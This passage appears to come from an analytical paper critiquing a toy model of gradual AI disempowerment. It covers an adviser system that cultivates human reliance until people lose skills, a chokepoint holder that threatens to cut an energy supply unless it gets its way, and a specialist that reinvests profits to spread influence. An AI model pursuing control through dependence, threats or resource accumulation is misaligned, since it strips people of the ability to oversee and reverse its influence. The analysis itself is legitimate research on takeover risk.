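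Fading reliance would also make the loss easier to reverse. If an adviser with a 90 percent hold stopped building reliance, and people's reliance faded by 5 percent a week, that hold would halve in about 14 weeks. But by then people might have forgotten how to decide without the adviser. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking her assistant's directions because they are usually right and a year later can't find the route alone. The model leaves out this loss of skill. Similarly, the specialist might reinvest its profits until it could affect other areas, as in the earlier calculation of how quickly a small share can grow.

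The model also assumes that people never fight back. Suppose the chokepoint holder's threat worked only half the time, and people otherwise seized the energy supply and regained everything. The expected number of areas changed would then be 2 instead of 4, and the system might prefer not to use its power. The specialist faces opponents who hold the other 60 percent of resources, so the result could depend on how well they cooperate. The adviser would probably meet the least resistance, because people who have come to want outcome 0 would have no reason to resist it.

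The four areas affect one another only through the energy supply, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. For instance, a system that controls public information might be able to change what people want from health care.

Finally, the model treats people as a single group with the same wishes. Suppose a tenth of them own the chokepoint holder, want outcome 0 and can tell the system what to do. They would gain control of every area, and everyone else would lose it. Stead and Hobbs would count this as extreme concentration of power if nobody could reverse it, but this would not be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense. The figures in the table would not change, because "people" there means those who want outcome 1.
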